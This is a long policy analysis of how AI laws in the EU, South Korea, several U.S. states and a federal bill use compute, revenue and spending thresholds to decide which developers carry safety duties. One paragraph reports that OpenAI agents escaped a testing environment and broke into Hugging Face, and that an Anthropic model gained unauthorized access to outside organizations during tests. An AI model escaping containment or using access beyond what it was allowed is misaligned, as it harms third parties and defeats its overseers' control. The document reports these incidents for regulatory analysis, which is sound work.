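The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act in 2026, did not change this test. The Commission's online edition, consolidated to July 27, 2026, marks passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and there are none in Articles 51, 52 and 53. The wording of the four systemic-risk duties in Article 55 is also unchanged since 2024.

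Since August 2, 2025, providers have had to notify the Commission, and the Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began a year later. In its account of that first year, the Commission says it received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and that most of the relevant providers signed the code. It doesn't say how many notifications it received, and it mentions no rebuttals or designations. There is therefore little public record so far of the exceptions meant to correct the compute threshold in both directions.

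Enforcement has moved faster. The rules for model evaluations and fines, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, came into force on August 10, 2026. On August 24, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler found supervision "very cooperative" until then. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which could help it learn of a large training run that a company has not reported.

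The first serious test came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office then sent requests to both companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to anonymous sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially,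 it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the systemic-risk rules, but there is disagreement about whether those rules cover a model during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question when it revealed the inquiry. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and that the duties apply from then on. Its reading seems better for a model that the company later sells, because otherwise the word "development" in Article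 55 would have little effect. It is weaker for a model that the company never releases. If the lawyers are right, a developer could exceed 10^25 FLOP, keep its most capable model for internal research and have few of these duties for that model.

The Commission also has limited staff for such cases. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office must read notifications, judge rebuttals and look for models below the threshold that deserve designation. That search is the easiest of these jobs to postpone because no provider is waiting for an answer, and postponing it favors a rival efficient enough to stay below the threshold.

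### South Korea's combined test

South Korea also uses a training-compute threshold, but a system must meet two other conditions as well. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and the law's Enforcement Decree applies the safety duties to an AI system only if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, it uses the most advanced AI technology, and its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. These duties would probably never apply to the newspaper publisher's model, and the publisher would have no presumption to rebut. But they also don't apply to a system trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it is. South Korea's test is therefore less likely than the EU's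 to burden a harmless model, but more likely to miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

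## Compute, revenue and spending tests in U.S. state laws and federal bills

California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold as South Korea, 10^26 operations, but combine it with a revenue test instead of conditions about technology and risk. The three states give light duties to any developer above the compute threshold. They add heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

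### The two-step state test

Under California's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or begins a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. It can therefore have duties before the model is finished. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to many tasks, so a model that only forecasts the weather would not qualify at any size. Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower its total by training with integers.

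The revenue test then separates large frontier developers from the rest. Gross revenue is a company's income before it subtracts any costs, so a developer that loses billions of dollars a year can still count as large. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would qualify because of its grocery sales.

Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that have the same controlling owner. If a group with $5 billion in revenue trains its models in a subsidiary that earns $20 million, the subsidiary is a large frontier developer. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control, and the definitions don't specify what ownership share amounts to control. It could therefore be unclear whether the revenue of a large technology company counts toward a lab it owns 40% of.

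Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company gets some time before the heavier duties apply. If a lab releases its first product in January 2027 and earns $900 million by the end of December, it has only the lighter duties throughout 2027, even while it takes customers from companies with the heavier ones. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028.

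The table shows which duties apply to which developers. Where the table gives a year, the duty starts on January 1 of that year, so only California's law is in force in December 2026.

| Duty | Who owes it | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | All frontier developers | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 2026, within 15 days | 2027, within 72 hours | 2027, within 72 hours |
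| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | 2026 | Not in the act | 2027 |
| Publish and follow a risk framework | Large frontier developers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large frontier developers | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Large frontier developers | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
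| File an ownership statement and help pay for oversight | Large frontier developers | No | 2027, renewed every two years | 2027, renewed every year |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | No | No | 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer their most advanced models nationwide. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an emerging patchwork. Both views have some merit. The coverage tests are almost identical, so a company has to work out its status only once, but deadlines and filings differ from state to state.

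The light duties take little work. The basic report on a new model needs only seven items, including the developer's website, the release date and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include them in the model documentation it would probably publish anyway. Incident reporting could take more work, but only if something goes badly wrong.

The Illinois audit checks compliance with the act, not whether the developer's safety measures are good enough. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and model reports, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. A developer with an undemanding framework can pass by following it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A company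 that becomes large after the rule takes effect has 90 days to hire an auditor.

The two groups also face different penalties. In the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, which risk up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident in New York therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 that passed the state Senate sets the same amounts and also applies them only to large frontier developers.

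### From training costs to revenue

California's first attempt at such a law, the vetoed SB 1047, applied its money test to the model instead of the company. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), a September legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 1047's duties, which were much heavier than those in today's state laws. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offense and 30% for later ones.

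SB 1047's training-cost test would have exempted larger and larger models as computing got cheaper. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler estimated, $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have spent $100 million on computing at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. At half that price, the same money would pay for about 2.9 × 10^26.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous than the models targeted by SB 1047." He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

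Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, but that is a reason to cover more models, not to reject a law that covers some of them. His objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because that law has the same compute threshold and exempts lower-revenue frontier developers from its main duties. SB 53 is easier to defend because it mostly requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, so covering a harmless model by mistake burdens its developer less.

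SB 53 had no revenue test at first. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group, which concluded that compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by proposing a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had just published.

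The same amendments deleted a proposed finding that the 10^26 threshold covered only well-resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If that finding was accurate, the revenue test mostly protected companies with a lot of investors' money and few sales, rather than companies that were small in the ordinary sense.

By September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

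But they created the lighter duties at the same time, so the changes did not help every developer. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue had no duties under the July amendments but has the lighter ones under the final law. One with $300 million went from the full duties to the lighter ones. The final law also counts affiliates' revenue. The July wording counted only the revenue of the "person" that trained the model, which might have let a large company avoid the law by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

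New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A model generally had to cost more than $100 million in compute to count as a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

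Governor Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and removed a clause on distilled models. Some summaries of the law still describe the old test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

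The new test is easier to apply because revenue appears in a company's accounts, while spending on computing for particular models may not. It also gives developers one definition to follow in three states. But spending is a better measure of how hard a company is trying to build advanced AI. A lab that spends $300 million training a frontier model before earning any revenue has only the light duties under the amended act, whereas the original act would have given it the full duties.

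### The spending tiers in the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bring back a spending test. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws and adds two tiers. To fall into either tier, a company must meet both a minimum for revenue and a minimum for spending on AI development, which it adds up over 36 months and across its affiliates.

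| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Risk framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fees |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

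A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. "Large frontier developer" means something different here than in the state laws. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the state threshold. Most companies that spend $1 billion on AI development and sell anything would probably meet the $50 million test, so spending would usually decide whether a developer is large.

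AI development spending includes money for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. This money counts regardless of how a company treats it in its accounts. For example, a developer that pays $600 million for training chips can't stay below the threshold by spreading the cost over several years in its financial statements.

The definition doesn't mention the cost of running finished models for customers. Many companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, and the bill has no rule for dividing their cost between the two. A company with spending near $1 billion could assign more of the chip cost to running models and stay in the lowest tier.

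Including security and evaluation in the bill's spending total is a mistake, though probably a small one. A developer that has spent $980 million on AI could enter the large tier by spending another $20 million on safety tests. The European Commission avoids this problem by leaving evaluations out of its compute total. The bill could exclude safety spending, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

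The 36-month period makes the test respond faster to growth than the state laws do. A company would check its totals on the first day of each month. The lab that earned $900 million in its first year would pass $50 million in its first month if its sales were steady. If it had already spent $1 billion on development, it would become large on February 1, and most of the heavier duties would begin 90 days later. Under the state laws, it would not qualify as large until the following January. The longer period also keeps one bad year from immediately freeing an established developer from its duties.

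Developers in the very large tier would face a deeper review than the Illinois audit. An independent verification organization, licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce, would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, so following a weak framework would not be enough. The bill defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would report at least every six months and recommend corrections.

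The smallest frontier developers would face more serious consequences than under New York's law. Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could apply even to a developer with no revenue, which would not have to write a framework.

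The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws this provision targets. Replacing them would change which companies have the heavier duties. A frontier developer with $700 million in yearly revenue but only $800 million in AI spending over three years would no longer need a framework. A frontier developer with $40 million in yearly revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would need one for the first time.

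The bill's definition of "affiliate" may need correction. The state laws cover both direct control and control through an intermediary, but the bill mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it might exclude a parent company that owns a lab directly, which is the most obvious kind of affiliate. This is presumably a drafting error, but it could matter a great deal to a lab whose parent has most of the revenue.

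### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends that laws on frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or the ways people use them. The bill's tiers partly follow this approach. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Many of the duties in these laws already concern how a whole company operates, such as protecting unreleased weights, managing the risks of internal use and listening to whistleblowers. A dangerous event may also involve several models, or one that the company never releases. It therefore makes some sense to decide which companies need to take on such duties, and are able to, before looking at individual models.

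A company-wide test also avoids some of the difficulty of counting compute for each model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can game the count if the rules cover only end-to-end training or exclude discarded branches of development. They could then leave much of their work out of the total. A company-wide spending test counts money spent on failed experiments the same as money spent on the final run, and nobody has to assign it to a particular model.

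The state laws and the federal bill are only partly company-based, since they all require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and spends $20 billion on AI over three years, but its largest model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. It has no duties under the state laws and would have none under the bill. If coverage depended only on revenue and spending, the company would have all the duties they impose.

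One objection is that a company's size does not show how dangerous its models are. Newsom's argument about small models also applies to companies, since a team with little money might build a model that is very good at designing viruses. Caputo (2025) says that targeting large companies lets regulators see who is scaling up pre-training and put the burden on the companies best able to bear it. But Caputo also sees growing evidence that progress no longer depends so heavily on pre-training. If new methods let more developers reach the frontier, a law aimed at a few large companies would miss some of them.

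How serious this is depends on whether advanced AI remains expensive. If developers move money from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a spending test still works because it counts both. It may work better than a compute threshold, since it also counts research and staff. But if a team can build a comparable model for $50 million, a $1 billion spending test would exempt it, and a compute threshold might too.

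Spending is also hard to compare between companies, which is partly why California's working group preferred compute to other cost measures. A company that designs its own chips may pay much less for the same computing than a rival that buys them at market prices. A lab in a country with lower salaries can hire more researchers for the same money. Either could train a model equal to a competitor's and report less spending.

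A law based only on the company could also burden harmless work. Large developers make many small models for tasks such as filtering spam, and a rule that covered all of them would repeat the problem Newsom saw in SB 1047. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act avoid this because their frameworks apply only to frontier models. It therefore seems worth keeping some test of the model, even when the company's size decides how much it must do. But the test doesn't have to be 10^26 operations, the threshold that lets an efficient competitor avoid every duty.

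### Four invented firms

Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. The first is a conglomerate that earns most of its money from shops and insurance but has a serious AI division. The second is a research lab that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing. The third is a start-up that sells access to its own frontier model. The fourth is a profitable software company that fine-tunes other developers' models, so it needs little training compute of its own. The training costs below are based on the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations.

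| | Conglomerate | Research lab | Start-up | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own compute for largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Cost of that compute | $210 million | $280 million | $140 million | $3.5 million |
| Revenue last year | $60 billion | None | $300 million | $2 billion |
| Revenue over 36 months | $170 billion | None | $450 million | $5.5 billion |
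| AI development spending over 36 months | $4 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

The next table applies each test to these figures. It omits the separate rules for fine-tuned models in SB 1047 and for distilled models in the original RAISE Act.

| Test | Conglomerate | Research lab | Start-up | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | None |
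| SB 53 as amended in July 2025 (not enacted in this form) | Full duties | None | Full duties | None |
| RAISE before its amendment | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | None |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as enacted | Heavy duties | Light duties | Light duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large tier | Lowest tier | Large tier | None |

The conglomerate has the heavy duties under every test. Under the state laws, revenue from its shops and insurance business would make it large even if it had spent very little on AI beyond one training run. Under the FRONTIER Act, its $170 billion in revenue isn't enough, and it reaches the large tier only because it has also spent $4 billion on AI. It would be in the lowest tier if it had spent $900 million and in the highest if it had spent $10 billion.

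The start-up has only the light duties in all three states because of the $500 million revenue threshold. It would have had the full duties under California's July 2025 version, which set the threshold at $100 million, and under New York's original spending test. It competes with the conglomerate for the same customers, has spent $2 billion on AI and can probably afford to write a framework. The FRONTIER Act would put both companies in the same tier, which is clearly better for competition between them.

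The research lab has the largest model of the four but avoids the heavy duties under every American law in force or soon to take effect. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't change this, because a company must meet both a revenue minimum and a spending minimum to enter a higher tier. The lab's $3 billion in spending is three times the minimum for the large tier, but it has no revenue. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, so the lab would have all the systemic-risk duties as soon as it placed the model on the European market.

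Exempting a lab without sales may do little immediate harm to competitors, because the lab takes no paying customers from them. But the public is still at risk, because thieves could steal the lab's weights or the model could cause damage during internal use. If the FRONTIER Act's large tier depended on spending alone, the lab would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Legislators who want to protect small companies would lose little by making that change, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small.

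The software company has no duties because it is not a frontier developer, even though its revenue and spending would meet both financial conditions for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models.

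Fine-tuning is less straightforward because it changes the model. All three state laws count compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so if the software company starts with a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the fine-tuned model counts as a frontier model. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. The company used only 5 × 10^24 operations, so it appears to be exempt. Illinois's definition leaves out the words "used, or intend to use" and refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications." The company is probably exempt there too, but the wording supports that reading less clearly.

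## Which developers and models fall above each line

New York's law covers large frontier developers but doesn't name them. Neither does the state's announcement of its registration portal, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). For now, outsiders have to use public estimates of compute and revenue to work out which companies meet each test.

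### The developers in December 2026

Most compute figures in the table come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP and the data behind it. The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Those for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, come from applying the 6 × P × D formula to numbers the companies published. Revenue figures are rounded, and those for private companies are estimates. Under the state laws, 2025 revenue counts until January 1, 2027, when 2026 revenue replaces it.

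| Developer | Largest training compute with an estimate | Revenue in 2025 | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | About $13 billion | Covered | Heavy duties | Probably top tier |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) | Several billion dollars | Covered | Heavy duties | Probably top tier |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | About $400 billion | Covered | Probably heavy duties | Probably top tier |
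| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary) | About $200 billion | Covered | Probably heavy duties | Probably top tier |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | More than $10 billion with affiliates | Covered | Heavy duties | Probably top tier |
| Amazon | None on the list | About $700 billion | Unclear | Heavy duties if it has a frontier model | Top tier if it has a frontier model |
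| Microsoft | None on the list | About $300 billion | Unclear | Heavy duties if it has a frontier model | Top tier if it has a frontier model |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Below $500 million | Probably covered | Probably none | Probably none |
| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | Unknown | Unclear | Probably none | Probably none |
| Moonshot | 3.0 × 10^24 (Kimi K2) | Unknown | Unclear | Probably none | Probably none |
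| Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 (Qwen2.5 72B) | More than $130 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | No estimate | Little or none | Only once it markets a model | Light duties at most | Lowest tier at most |

These estimates cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they are closer to a minimum for each developer than to its current level. The compliance documents described earlier are better evidence of whether the laws cover OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the estimate for GPT-4.5 is below the American threshold.

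Google's status under the state laws is a safe inference. Gemini 1.0 Ultra dates from 2023, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that started at 5 × 10^25 and kept pace would have passed 10^26 within six months. The same inference is less certain for Meta, because Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI made its estimate.

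Amazon and Microsoft are harder to place. Epoch AI reviewed Microsoft's releases closely and put none of them on its list. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, but these investments do not make either company a frontier developer. The affiliate rule combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't treat one company's model as another's.

OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some of that pays for running models for customers, but the rest is probably enough to meet the $10 billion spending minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The upper tiers fit Representative Scott Franklin's description of the bill, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, as focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The lowest tier is broader, because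 a start-up could enter it by training one large enough model.

The state revenue test currently makes little difference among these companies. Every developer known or likely to be above 10^26 operations has far more than $500 million in revenue, and only Safe Superintelligence, a research lab with billions of dollars from investors, might avoid the heavy duties because it sells so little. The test would matter more if Mistral trained a frontier model, because Mistral would have only the light duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Whether DeepSeek met the test would depend partly on the revenue of High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, which would count because the same person controls both.

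### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, identifies 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI named another 22 that probably fell below that level but may have reached it. To find candidates, its researchers reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware for a very large training run, then searched benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded open models. They counted a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model.

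Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other developers include the Saudi oil company Aramco, whose Metabrain model took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If Aramco offered the model in Europe, it would probably want to rebut the presumption, like the newspaper publisher in the earlier example.

Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 are the only models on the list with estimates above 10^26. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, brings the number of models above that line to at least three. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are listed without a figure because Epoch AI could not estimate their compute from their performance.

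Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects much larger numbers. Its median scenario has about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A model is notable if it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, cost a great deal to train or has historical importance.

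For its projection, Epoch AI first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from the investment in the computing cluster, the performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year, and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below the largest run's roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, and adjusts this distribution for the number of models it expects to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

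The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, there would be about 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads widely, there would be about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. A wide spread is at least physically possible, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

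Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, three to nine times as many as are on Epoch AI's list.

Only three models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than the 30 projected for the start of 2027. This gap reflects the limits of the public record more than a flaw in the projection, since the list of models is well over a year old. The fivefold yearly growth measured in November 2026 is slightly faster than the 4.6-fold growth the projection assumed. Yet in September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026.

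*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud used about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips that could together perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Running them for three months at 40% utilization gives roughly 1.3 × 10^27. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses the same figure for Mythos 5. The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows how much compute a company with that hardware could have used, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have used a different amount.

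A regulator would also have fewer companies to oversee than there are models above a threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch AI's projection and warns that a threshold drawn for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple hundred. But if the developers in the projection release as many models each as those on the list of 33, about 70 developers would account for 200 models. Each would write one risk framework but publish a report for every new frontier model, and the laws may also require separate reports for substantially modified versions that Epoch AI doesn't count.

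### Capable models below the thresholds

Some of the best evidence that compute and capability diverge comes from a test Epoch AI ran on its methods. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. In the test, its researchers left such models out of the fitting and tried to predict each one's compute.

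Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but it performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. One of Meta's Llama 3 models was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 and performed like one trained with 2.0 × 10^25. If the European test measured performance on these benchmarks instead of compute, both models would probably be above the threshold. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the Qwen result could be chance. The DeepSeek-V2 result is less likely to be chance, because that model performed like one trained with 4.6 times its compute.

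In November 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on Kimi K2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 44.9% with tools, against 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, it scored 71.3%, against 74.9% for GPT-5. The new model would be above the European threshold only if Moonshot had more than tripled K2's original training compute. Developers get such results in large part through efficient training and distillation, which later sections cover.

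Both companies have released stronger models since. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) reports eight flagship releases between April 12 and April 30, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Customers could therefore choose between new models from covered developers and from developers that are probably exempt.

DeepSeek's newer model is probably much closer to the European threshold than V3 was. *Models Table* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion. If the same share of parameters is active for each token as in V3, about 88 billion are active, and pre-training would pass 10^25 FLOP at 19 trillion tokens. That is quite plausible, since V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. Passing 10^26 FLOP would take about 190 trillion tokens. On these assumptions, V4-Pro could be on either side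 of the European threshold but is almost certainly below the American one.

Even some of the strongest American models may have been below 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern, and if GPT-5 used no more compute than the estimate for GPT-4.5, it was below the American threshold when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

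The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports scores of 150 for GPT-5 and 152 for its successor GPT-5.2, released four months later. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line, scores 152.9, effectively a tie with GPT-5.2 given the uncertainty in both scores. A company's cheaper models can therefore match a rival's flagship, and its customers may not be using its largest model.

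State laws require a frontier developer to publish model reports only for its frontier models, so it could release a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably publish safety results anyway, as they did before the laws existed.

The laws cover only some direct competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI appear to have the same main duties under both the European and the state laws, and Meta probably does too. Their Chinese rivals and Mistral have no duties in American states as long as their training compute stays below 10^26 operations. Europe covers more developers, but its threshold probably includes Mistral Large 2 while excluding DeepSeek-V3, which used about a sixth as much compute. Mistral may therefore have systemic-risk duties in its home market that DeepSeek did not have there for V3, unless the Commission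 designated that model.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

Developers used to publish more about how they trained their models. Of the eight flagship models in alckasoc's review, only DeepSeek-V4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni came with full technical reports. GPT-5.5 came with a system card, which mainly covers testing and safety, and the other five came with launch posts or model cards. The public therefore knows least about how models are trained at the companies whose legal status is supposed to depend on that training.

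Companies have a commercial reason to keep parameter counts and training data secret, because these can show competitors how they work. The laws do little to reduce this secrecy. A European provider doesn't have to publish the compute estimate it gives the Commission, and the model reports that the state laws require don't have to include training compute.

Researchers have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI used benchmark scores and noted a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. For Grok 2, it used the training time, the available hardware and public statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Epoch AI labels nine of its 33 estimates high-precision and ten speculative.

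The margin of error in a compute estimate is often wider than the gap between a covered model and an exempt one. In its main database, Epoch AI considers a "confident" record accurate within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. For a confident estimate of 5 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI gives a narrower range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but that range still crosses the American threshold.

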